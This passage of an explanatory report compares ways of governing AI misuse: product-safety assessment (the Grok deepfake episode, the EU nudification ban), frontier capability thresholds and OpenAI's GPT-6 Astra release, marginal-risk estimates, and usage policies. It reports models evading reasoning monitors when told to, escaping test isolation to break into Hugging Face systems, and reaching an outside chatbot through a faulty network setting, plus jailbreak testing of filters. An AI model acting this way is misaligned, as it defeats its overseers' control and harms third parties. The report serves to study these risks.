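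The driver means no harm and would probably be horrified to learn that the sharpening tool invented the number plate. A warning might help, but a tool that leaves unreadable characters unreadable would be much better and would inconvenience honest users very little.

Remedies for sexualised images cost more, because a company that blocks all changes to clothing also loses customers who want to see themselves in a new coat. It may prefer to keep the feature and rely on filters. Suppose people request ten million edits a day, and one request in 1,000 is for a sexualised image of a real person. Filters that stop 99% of those 10,000 requests will still let through 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. Even filters that stop 99.99% will let through about one a day. An assessor who reports only the filters' success rate will greatly understate the residual risk.

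To estimate that rate, the company has to test the filter against attempts to get around it. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how they do this in their auditing work. They test for the same harm under progressively harder conditions, convert each result into a severity score from 0 to 5, and grade the system on the worst result. An average would hide the failure of a system that refuses a plain request but complies after slight persuasion. The image editor's testers might start with a blunt request for a nude, then add a false medical reason, then ask for a series of small, seemingly harmless changes.

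Galdon Clavell and colleagues also leave a visible gap in the assessment wherever they know of a way for harm to occur but have no test for it. One such gap is data leaking between customers, the harm in the last row of the table. The company could likewise mark that row "not tested" so that readers don't mistake it for "safe".

### The Grok episode

A very similar product went wrong when Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, its chatbot built into the social media platform X. In late December 2025, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, xAI added an image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. Users could share the images on the same platform where they had found the photographs. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that the tool had generated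 at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January 2026 alone.

X's early response was to point to a statement from its Safety account warning users that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). By mid-January, X had also promised to change the tool so that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, 2026, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*). If X could add such a block within about two weeks of the outcry, it is hard to see why it couldn't have done so at launch. However, the promise doesn't show how well the block worked, and it left people elsewhere with less protection.

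Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Among other things, Ofcom (2026) set out to establish whether X had assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and whether it had updated that assessment before making significant changes to its service. It asked the same about risks to children. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that adds an image editor to its platform can therefore break the law by failing to reassess the risk before launch, as well as by leaving illegal pictures online.

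The investigation also exposed a gap in that Act. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Act doesn't generally cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where the pictures spread, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. A product-safety regulator would have started with the image editor, wherever people used it.

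Other authorities looked more directly at the product. On 3 February, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into how Grok was developed and deployed, including whether X and xAI had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The European Commission had opened one on 26 January. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, French prosecutors began a criminal investigation, India sent X a formal notice, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

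Ofcom warned in February that investigations like this one typically take months, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October 2026. The feature caused harm within days, and a fine can't make people forget a picture they have seen. Supporters of the product-safety view consider this the best reason to require the assessment before launch.

### How the EU banned "nudification" apps

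The Digital Omnibus began as an attempt to simplify the AI Act. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* recounts that the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, about a month before Grok's new feature appeared. The outrage over Grok changed its contents. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

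The ban is an addition to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate material made without the person's consent. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by releasing a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can get without significant technical modification. A general assistant can therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never intended this use.

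A deployer breaks the European Union's ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental generation doesn't count. Most providers, by contrast, are judged by what they should have foreseen. Someone who makes such pictures privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act and is left to criminal law.

According to the amendment's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when people try foreseeable ways round them. Examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. However, lawmakers didn't insist on the first of the ISO remedies. The preamble says that the ban shouldn't stop providers from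 developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images, so a provider may keep a dangerous ability if its safeguards are adequate.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, had argued in April that providers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable for misuse by third parties or for jailbreaks. It was particularly worried about open-source developers. The final law partly addresses this concern. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and the ban doesn't cover outcomes that require significant technical modification. But a provider can't use a simple jailbreak as an excuse if it could have expected it.

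The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini will usually fall outside it, even if she finds the picture humiliating. Testing also carries legal risk, because a tester who checks whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material may end up producing some. The preamble allows for red-teaming where national law provides a defence, so testers' legal protection depends on the country they work in.

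Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever national authority or EU office brings the case. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but a duty to assess risks is unlikely to sway operators who built a site for this purpose, and has a better chance of working on large companies with other business to lose.

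### Products without a single purpose

The harder objection to the product-safety view is that general-purpose models have no single intended purpose. An engineer can list most of the foolish things people will do with a shredder, but there is no obvious end to the foreseeable misuses of a model that writes, programs, translates and edits pictures. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 published classifications of AI risk and note that one catalogue contains more than 1,700 risks. No developer can test for them all before every release, and one that tries may spend as much time on trivial risks as on grave ones.

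Lawmakers also face this difficulty. When the UK government confirmed plans to ban nudification tools, Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that people were asking whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok. A law that covers only tools made for nudification would not cover Grok, the product that caused the outcry. The EU avoids this problem by considering what a system foreseeably produces, and it also has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

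Defenders of the product-safety view reply that an assessor doesn't need to list every use, because uses can be grouped by the severity of the harm and who would suffer it. There are countless ways to ask for a sexualised picture of a classmate, but they all lead to the same harm to the same kind of victim, and a check on the finished picture can catch many of them even if nobody predicted the wording. Beyerer and Müller-Quade take a similar approach in *Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse*. They start with what needs protection, such as people's physical and psychological integrity, privacy or property, which makes a much shorter list than the possible uses.

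Grouping also helps the developer choose a remedy. If the harm is severe and falls on children or on people who never agreed to the risk, the developer should look for a design change. If it can't find one, or an adequate guard, it should hold back the feature. If the harm is mild and falls on an adult user who can see it and undo it, a notice may be enough. The same image editor can spoil a holiday photograph or produce a fake nude of a schoolgirl, and the assessor should give the second use more attention because its consequences are worse.

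This reply largely works for harms that people already understand. Forgers were altering photographs long before AI, so the makers of an image editor have no excuse for failing to anticipate fake nudes or false evidence. The reply works less well when a new model can do something its developer hasn't discovered, because an assessor can't rate the severity of a use, or work out who is exposed to it, without some idea of what the model can do.

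## The view that assessment should start from dangerous capabilities

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but specialists can name a few abilities that would let a malicious user harm people on a huge scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The largest AI developers therefore start by checking whether a new model has these abilities. They describe their methods in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models).

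The main argument for starting from dangerous capabilities is that some harms are too severe for developers to rely on learning from mistakes. A company that launches an image editor with a weak filter can improve the filter after complaints, though too late for the first victims. An engineered pandemic, however, could kill millions before anyone traced the cause. A developer therefore has to check whether a system could help cause such harm, even if nobody has yet tried to use it that way.

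Testing for an ability also means that assessors have to guess much less about users. If a model can't give useful help with a weapon, it doesn't matter who asks or how they word the request. A jailbreak can get past a filter because the model still has the ability that the filter hides, but it can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. And if skilled testers can't find the ability, the developer doesn't need to add safeguards against it that would also hinder biology students.

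Commercial pressure is another reason to set the limits early. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent a lot of money on it and a rival may be about to release something similar, so managers will be tempted to judge a worrying test result leniently. Such leniency is harder to hide if the company announced a year earlier which results would delay a release.

### How a framework works

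METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or not release the model. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. An outsider therefore can't tell from the existence of a policy whether anything in it could stop a release.

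METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes through the steps in detail for an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and warns that the framework's safeguards may not be sufficient.

The imaginary developer begins by reviewing risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. It always examines four:

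- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

It adds other risks that come from the model's advanced abilities and could significantly affect society, considering how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could repair it.

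The developer then narrows each risk to something testable. METR leaves radiological weapons out of the CBRN threshold because it expects even a successful attack to kill relatively few people. It leaves out nuclear weapons because the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which a model can't supply. This leaves chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people, a risk that biologists and chemists can investigate.

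The next step is to set tiers, or levels of danger, for each risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the developer's current models can do, which forces the developer to plan for the next tier. A model reaches METR's cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The weapons tier is less precise. A model reaches it by giving expert-level, interactive guidance that "significantly" improves a non-expert's chances. To avoid arguing over that word, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does as well on biology benchmarks as three 2025 models whose developers had already taken precautions. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study, can overturn the presumption. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on a developer that wants to treat its model as harmless.

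Company policies commonly define their weapons tiers by who receives the help and what they could make with it. In the Microsoft policy that METR quotes, a model is "medium" if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon. It is "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education making a known weapon, or to an expert making a new one. A model can reach "critical" by making a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to make. OpenAI also uses "Critical", but only for models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or that can complete the whole process without human help. Readers therefore can't compare two companies' models by the names of their levels.

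During testing, the developer has to try hard to bring out what the model can do, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Only seven of the twelve policies cover this process, called elicitation. METR's example also requires a safety margin, so that a model just below a tier doesn't count as clearly safe.

The safeguards depend on the tier. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's imaginary developer removes hazardous material from the training data, keeps the weights private and protects them from most thieves, and checks the identity of anyone who wants advanced help in these fields. It also trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, and confirms that thousands of hours of red-teaming don't uncover a universal jailbreak. For cyberattacks, METR asks only for "best-effort" refusal training and filtering, presumably because a cyberattack is less likely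 to kill many people and because the same skills help defenders.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, groups current practices by where they act. Filtering the training data and later refusal training change the model itself, while monitoring and access control operate outside it. Pre-deployment evaluations help the developer choose among these measures and set the conditions of release.

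Finally, the developer decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and then proceeds, adds safeguards or stops. This judgment is much less precise than a capability test such as an eight-hour hacking challenge. METR's example lets independent assessors inform the decision but doesn't always require them.

### Three current frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all revised or supplemented their frameworks in 2026. The frameworks still overlap a good deal on what to test for but differ on what would stop a release.

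| | Misuse they look for | What leads to a stop | Who can overrule or check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons and cyber operations, in the version current in December 2025 | No hard commitment to pause since February 2026 | A separate trust can request external review of the company's risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | A model reaches a critical level before suitable safeguards are ready | Mainly people inside the company |
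| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks | At "High", no release until safeguards are sufficient; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Leadership can reject its advisers' recommendation; a board committee oversees |

All three also look for dangers that don't require a malicious user, such as AI that speeds up AI research so much that no one can supervise it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a conventional set of thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. In May 2026, the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. This framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The two documents may define catastrophic risk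 differently, so a model could be a concern under one and not the other.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, then sets each level at the minimum ability this would require. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new levels an improvement but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

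Anthropic has made the biggest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on published risk reports, a plan for future safety work and recommendations for the whole industry. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This lets the trust check the company's reasoning but not veto releases.

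The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepted that it was Anthropic's fault that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the honesty but objected that the company now relies on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

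Both have a point. Anthropic could rewrite its promise at any time, so the promise was never a firm barrier and the company gave up less than it may appear. But outsiders can see when a company crosses a written limit. It is much harder for them to tell when a company has broken a promise merely to weigh benefits against risks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The *Preparedness Framework* affected a decision in OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

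On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at this level. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer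 as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file.

The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. It had trained Astra to refuse more reliably, imposed stricter limits on accounts it considered risky, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access later. On 1 September, it declared that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model two days later. Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release.

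The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and to give the public a general assistant without its most dangerous functions. A product-safety engineer would recognise this as leaving a hazardous feature out of the design.

The final judgement is harder to check. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI considered the model safe enough to release partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Someone else could decide to wait based on the same results,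 and the word "sufficiently" is too vague to show which decision is right.

### Harm during testing

A model can also cause harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. No malicious user was involved, and a check just before release would have come too late.

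OpenAI has since extended its assessment to the whole life of a model, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage begins, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave well. Once employees use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI must rely more on the model's own training. Public release adds users who want to cause harm.

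OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An incident in September shows why giving that order promptly matters as much as being able to carry it out. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November, the work stops automatically when the system detects that a model has reached the internet.

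### From ability to likelihood

A capability threshold shows whether a model could help with an attack, but not how likely anyone is to use it for one. Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* (2024) separates three kinds of evidence about the likelihood of harmful use. Plausibility tests check whether a system can do something harmful. Performance tests measure how well it does it. Observed use is evidence that people are using the system for that purpose. The framework covers only likelihood and leaves severity to other research.

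In invoice fraud, a criminal poses as a company's supplier and asks the accounts department to send the next payment to a new bank account. A tester can check in a few minutes whether a model could plausibly be misused for this, by giving it some details about an invented supplier and asking for the email. If the email is believable, the misuse is plausible. But that is little evidence of danger, because a criminal with a template could have written a believable email too. A refusal doesn't rule the danger out either, since a reworded request may succeed.

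For a performance test, researchers could agree with several firms to send their staff harmless imitations of the fraud. The model would write half of the emails and experienced fraud investigators would write the rest. If staff approve 3% of the model's requests and 2% of the investigators', the model is more convincing. If both succeed equally often but the model writes an email in seconds, the danger is the number of emails it can produce. The results may differ from those of real fraud, because firms that volunteer are probably more careful than most, and because a real criminal also needs a bank account and a way to move the money.

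Evidence of observed use would come from the developer's records of suspicious accounts, and from banks and the police. This is the only direct evidence that criminals want the model's help, but it is incomplete. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, and victims usually can't tell whether a machine wrote a scam email. A lack of known cases could therefore mean that criminals aren't using the model or that nobody has noticed.

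Before release, an assessor can run only the first two kinds of test on the new model and must infer the results of the third from how people used earlier models. People often mistake the first kind of evidence for the third. For example, a single convincing email supports the claim that AI can write fraudulent emails, but not the claim that AI is causing a wave of fraud.

### Marginal risk

Even if criminals use a model every day, it may add little harm if they would have committed the same crimes without it. Marginal risk is the harm that a system adds to what people could already do. For a crime such as invoice fraud, a simple formula is:

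added harm = (N1 × p1 − N0 × p0) × L

N0 is the number of attempts without the system and p0 is the share that succeed. N1 and p1 are the same quantities with the system available, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt.

Suppose criminals would make 10,000 attempts a year without the model and succeed in 2% of them, which gives 200 frauds. With the model, they make 15,000 attempts and succeed in 3%, which gives 450. If each fraud costs the victim $20,000, the model adds 250 frauds and $5 million in losses. Attributing all 450 frauds to the model would overstate the added losses as $9 million.

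The formula also shows where the added harm comes from. At a success rate of 3%, the 5,000 new attempts produce 150 frauds, or $3 million. The other $2 million comes from a higher success rate in attempts that criminals would have made anyway. The developer might therefore prioritize limits on generating or sending emails in bulk. If its safeguards prevent 60% of the added frauds, 100 remain, and the residual harm is $2 million a year.

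All these numbers are hard to find. Many victims of fraud never report it, so even the present number of attempts is uncertain. After release, nobody can observe N0, the number of frauds criminals would have attempted without the model. The success rate may rise as the emails improve, then fall when firms start telephoning suppliers to confirm changes of account. The 60% may be too optimistic, since some of the criminals the safeguards stop will switch to another company's model.

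For catastrophes, the uncertainty is far greater. If experts can't say whether a model raises the yearly chance of a deadly attack by one in 10,000 or one in a million, their estimates of the added harm will differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree on how many people would die. This is a good reason for frameworks to use capability thresholds, since testers can at least partly measure capabilities.

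Developers also have to choose a baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021, and a Google DeepMind threshold for CBRN weapons uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents gradual increases in danger from going unnoticed. If each new model raised the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous one, a developer comparing only consecutive models could call every release a minor change, even though the number would have risen by 63% after ten releases.

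Comparing a model with what is already available serves a different purpose, which is to estimate how much harm withholding it would prevent. If an equally capable model is free to download, withholding the new one may prevent very little. This reasoning can easily become an excuse, though. According to METR, the threshold in Meta's policy is based on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Taken literally, this wording might mean that the second company to build an equally dangerous model never reaches the threshold, because the first company's model already offers the same help.

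### What the thresholds leave out

Neither invoice fraud on this scale nor thousands of fake sexual images would come close to a catastrophic threshold. Critics of the capability view object that it directs the most demanding checks at disasters that may never happen, while people suffer from more ordinary crimes every day. Small losses spread over millions of victims can also add up to enormous harm, even if no single case looks like an emergency.

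The Grok episode supports this objection. In December 2025, METR listed xAI among the twelve companies that had published a policy. xAI's framework covered loss of control and malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons. That same month, xAI released Grok's image-editing feature. Anyone who took the framework's existence as a sign that xAI assessed its products thoroughly would have been wrong, though the episode doesn't show that the framework failed to prevent the disasters it mainly addressed.

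Developers reply that these frameworks are only one part of their safety work. Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's other practices for responsible AI. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported results on the cyber threshold together with results on requests for help with fraud and violent attacks, and on how the model treats users under 18. There are sensible reasons to separate work on dangerous capabilities from work on ordinary harms. Developers can often correct a common harm after release, and a team that handles thousands of everyday complaints may never address a danger that nobody has complained about. Some frameworks also cover ordinary harms, such as child sexual exploitation in Cohere's and large-scale unlawful discrimination in Nvidia's.

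The reply shows that developers look for common harms, but not that finding them would delay a release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards are sufficient. Its safety overview for Astra makes no similar promise about fraud. The overview says that Astra handles such requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but that improvement doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough to release.

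Developers could also use this method to set thresholds for common harms. For example, the maker of an image editor could announce that it won't launch a feature while ordinary users can still use it to make sexualised pictures of real people. Testing this would be far easier than testing whether a novice could make a biological weapon, since testers would need only the editor and photographs of consenting adults. The EU's ban on nudification apps already requires providers to do something similar for realistic intimate images, but developers still largely choose their own thresholds for fraud.

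## The view that misuse is best governed through usage rules and monitoring

Fraud is hard to test for before release because a fraudulent email can match an honest one word for word. A supplier or a thief could write "Please pay this month's invoice into our new account." Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, used this problem to argue that nobody can judge most misuse by examining the model alone. In a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, the malicious part is usually the linked page or the attachment, and the model that writes the text has access to neither. A developer therefore could not reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

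Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where people know more about the context. An email provider can scan the attachment, a bank can notice that a supplier's account details have changed, and the company that hosts the model can review all of an account's requests. A usage policy supports that last check because it sets out in advance what customers may not do and gives the company grounds for closing an account.

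### What a model can and can't know

The same difficulty arises beyond fraud. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Refusing to write falsehoods wouldn't stop propaganda either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A model also can't determine whether the essay a student requests is homework.

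They allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so training a model to refuse such requests makes sense. They first listed fake intimate images as another exception, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture consented. But they still think a developer can reasonably block all nudes, because honest users lose little, whereas refusing all emails would make an assistant nearly useless. Their argument is mainly about people who intend harm. It leaves out people who rely on bad medical or legal advice, and they agree that studying the model is useful there.

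McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw a similar contrast from traditional engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, while people who work on the safety of frontier models typically look at questions that aren't tied to a particular application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket conclusion, arguing that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. Cullen's position is more defensible, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of it in the exceptions they make.

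Narayanan and Kapoor's premise also holds less well than it did in 2024, when a model typically received one request and returned some text. Models now often work as agents that use tools to carry out long jobs, so they have much more information about what a job is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently engaged in Russian espionage, whose AI workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims. Carrying out all of those steps gives a model far better evidence of wrongdoing than a request to polish one email. Narayanan and Kapoor had given an attack automated from start to finish as an example of what testers should warn about early, and such an attack appeared about two years later.

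The argument from context also supports publishing model weights, since a developer loses less protection by doing so if most of the defences are elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) reviewed studies of disinformation, biological weapons, hacking, fake intimate images and scams, and found that most hadn't clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models over closed models or older tools.

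*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of a recommended risk assessment. The assessor specifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Existing defences matter a great deal. For example, a model that writes better phishing emails adds little risk if mail filters catch the emails by their links.

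Using this framework, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for fake intimate images. Their judgement about images has held up well. Their judgement about software flaws came long before GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unreported flaws during a test, and applying it to a downloadable model of similar ability would be unwise.

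### What usage policies contain

A usage policy binds everyone who uses a provider's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies to people chatting in Anthropic's apps, businesses that build on its models and those businesses' customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) are shorter but cover many of the same topics.

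All three companies forbid fraud, child sexual abuse material and bypassing their safety filters. Many of the bans depend on facts that a model can't check. Anthropic, for instance, forbids looking for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, so a request that is legitimate from the owner is forbidden from someone who lacks that authorisation.

Anthropic allows high-risk uses of its models on certain conditions. When customers use the models for recommendations about a person's medical treatment, legal position, job, credit or housing, a qualified person must review each recommendation and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. Anthropic earlier limited such requirements to outputs that consumers see, but now also applies them to internal decisions, such as an employer's ranking of applicants. It waives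 the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, where a mistake costs the insurer rather than the claimant.

Providers make exceptions for people they trust. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security and life-science specialists can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions case by case. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These grounds are broad, but Google gives researchers no procedure for applying. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI requires users to get its approval for police, intelligence and national security uses.

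Business customers who use a provider's model must also follow its rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* require anyone who builds and shares a customised version of ChatGPT to make sure it complies with the usage policies. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do, and requires chatbots that serve the public to disclose that they are AI.

Downloadable models can come with rules too. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, incorporates a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who redistributes the model must pass the licence on, and Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks it.

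Security research and medical advice show how much the four sets of rules differ.

| | Security research | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed on the researcher's own systems, or with the owner's authorisation; vetted users can apply for adjusted safeguards | A qualified person must review advice on an individual's diagnosis or treatment before the individual receives it; the customer must disclose the use of AI |
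| OpenAI | No malicious hacking or breaches of others' systems, and no unsolicited safety testing; selected partners may get exceptions | No tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has an appropriate role |
| Google | No content that facilitates phishing or malware; a scientific purpose may justify an exception | No automated healthcare decisions that materially damage people's rights without human supervision; no deceptive claims of expertise |
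| Meta (Llama 3.1) | No malicious code | No unlicensed practice of medicine |

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends a dose of painkiller for a particular child. Anthropic's policy would require a pharmacist to check the recommendation before the parent saw it, though the chatbot could explain how the drug works without review. OpenAI's rule would also require a professional to be involved. Google's might not apply, because answering a parent's question is hardly an automated decision about anyone's rights. If no professional were involved, the chatbot could therefore break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules while complying with Google's.

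OpenAI has improved its rule on medical advice by directing it at those who build or offer tools for others. Practice Source quotes the October 2025 version, which banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. People could read that as forbidding them to ask about their own rash. The present rule is more practical because a pharmacy chain can put a pharmacist on duty, whereas a parent usually can't find one at midnight.

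Under their security rules, Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation and OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing, so an independent researcher who checks whether the safeguards work may lose access for doing so.

### From an automatic flag to a ban

OpenAI used to review many applications before they launched. In October 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval, and about two weeks later it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. A reviewer could ask a developer about its plans, but reviewing every application becomes impractical when so many people are building them. Monitoring scales better but detects many problems only after they start.

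Enforcement usually begins with software that scans for suspicious activity and may block an answer at once. Anthropic notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. This is fair, because someone with a legitimate reason, such as a nurse, may ask the same question as a poisoner. Human reviewers then examine some of the flagged activity. Google promises, on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, to notify users when it confirms a violation, and warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their AI products or their whole Google account. Users can appeal. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them.

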